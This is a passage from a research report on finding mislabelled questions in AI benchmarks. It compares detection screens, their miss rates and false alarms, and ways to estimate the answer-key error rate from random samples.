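Several recent methods try to find bad questions without checking them all. They are useful for cleaning a large dataset before an experiment, but they all miss many errors.

One way to find flawed questions is to look for odd patterns in the answers of many models. Normally, a model that does well on the whole benchmark is more likely to get any particular question right. If weak models pass a question that strong ones fail, the listed answer may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to rank the questions in nine benchmarks, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real flaw.

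Truong and colleagues tested the method on 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of these questions as invalid. The method found flaws quickly at first, then more slowly, and none of its statistical signals found all 88. It works best with answers from 60 to 80 varied models, which researchers may have for a public benchmark but not for questions they have just written.

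An AI model, o1, also reviewed 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of its flags were correct. We can learn little about wrong keys from that figure, because only about one of the questions had a wrong answer in the key. About 30 were faulty, but 93% of the faults were grading problems, such as a program that rejected "$7.00" because the key listed "$7".

Land used a related method and reported that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. An AI model made those judgements, so the 95% figure partly measures agreement between AI systems. Of the 874 items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Because there were many more unflagged items, the method missed roughly four in ten of the bad items.

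A simpler screen is to give each question to several leading models and have people inspect every question that at least one model gets wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* applied this screen to samples from fifteen older benchmarks. In the fourteen without images, people removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to another 26. Most of the problems they found were therefore badly written questions, which shrink the measured gap between protocols less than reversed entries in the answer key do.

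This screen can't find an error that every model repeats, so its counts are lower limits. Truong and colleagues later found 16 more invalid questions in GSM8K. The errors the screen misses are also the ones an AI judge is most likely to repeat.

In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the names of unrelated cities. The listed answer should then be obvious, so a question that models still fail is suspicious. Models still failed 30 of 4,000 questions from four benchmarks. Song and Park attributed 21 of these failures to the method, as when a question asked which option was *not* an example of something and a city name became a correct answer. Three of the other nine questions had a wrong answer in the key.

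Experts judged nine of 373 MMLU questions to be flawed. The city-name test flagged two questions, both correctly, and missed the other seven flaws. Adding an AI classifier raised the number of flags to 11, but only four were right. These rates are very uncertain because there were only nine flaws. One likely reason for the misses is that a false answer on the right topic still looks better than a random city, so the models choose it and the test doesn't flag the wrong entry.

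*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides a much larger test in image classification, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, all of which people have relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got "wrong", 61% were. Guo is mainly concerned with benchmarks that deliberately keep such images because they seem hard, but selecting images that every classifier gets "wrong" can also help find labelling errors.

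As a detector, it finds only about a fifth of the wrong labels. A looser screen that flags every image one classifier gets wrong finds about three fifths, but people then have to inspect a quarter of all the images, and only 28% of those have a wrong label. The trade-off is even worse when models have to locate objects within images. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a method that found nearly every error was right about only 0.4% to 2% of its flags, so people would have to inspect 50 to 250 flags per error.

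For comparing two protocols, checking the questions on which they disagree works better than any of these screens. If the errors are random, only about 7 of the 70 disagreements will have a wrong key entry, which is a poor rate for a detector, but those 7 are all the errors that affect the gap. An outside screen would waste effort on questions where the protocols agree, and it could introduce a milder form of one-sided checking. If the screening models tend to answer as the debate judges do, the screen will find more of the errors that lower debate's score than of those that lower consultancy's.

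### Estimating the error rate from a sample

Experimenters need an estimate of ε to decide whether checking the key is worthwhile, and to correct the measured gap if they don't check it. They usually get one by checking a random sample of entries and taking the share that are wrong. The sample has to be random because a list of suspicious questions will have a far higher error rate than the rest of the key. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for ε when the key is large.

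| Share wrong in the sample | 100 entries checked | 200 entries checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–3.7% | 0–1.9% |
| 3% | 1.0–8.5% | 1.4–6.4% |
| 10% | 5.5–17.5% | 6.6–14.9% |

Doubling the sample narrows the intervals by only about 30% when the sample contains some errors. If 10 of 100 entries are wrong, one correctly keyed question could be worth from 1.26 to 2.37 noisy ones. With 20 wrong out of 200, the range is 1.33 to 2.03. In the example with human judges, (c + r)/c was 1.1, which is below both ranges, so even the smaller sample is enough to show that checking is better. A ratio of 1.6 would fall inside both ranges, so neither sample would be enough to decide.

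A sample from the whole key may not give the right factor for correcting the gap, because errors may be more common where the protocols disagree. An experimenter who can't check all the disagreements can check a random subset of them. The corrected gap on that subset, multiplied by the disagreement rate, is an unbiased estimate of the gap on all the questions, even if the errors aren't random.

The intervals also don't account for the checker's own mistakes. When Guo had one annotator label images from ImageNet-Hard without seeing the original labels, 41% of those labels in one part of the dataset appeared to be wrong. Correcting for errors the annotator missed raised the estimate to 57%. In another dataset, ImageNet-A, the annotator's labels implied an error rate of 10%, but a check using two AI models gave only 4%.

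False alarms can matter as much when errors are rare. If 3% of the entries are wrong and the checker finds them all but also rejects 5% of the correct ones, the estimated error rate is about 8%.

Even the two complete relabellings of ImageNet differ, putting the share of wrong labels at 11.1% and 15.7%. They agreed for only 86% of images on whether the original label was right. The 4.6-point difference is about as large as the margin of error from checking 200 entries, so a second independent checker may help more than checking another hundred entries.

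Experimenters can also use a few expert checks alongside the full noisy key. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* proposes a statistical model, Maven, that combines the two for yes-or-no tasks. Maven's estimates of a model's performance are less biased than those from crowd-sourced labels alone and vary less than those from the few expert labels alone.
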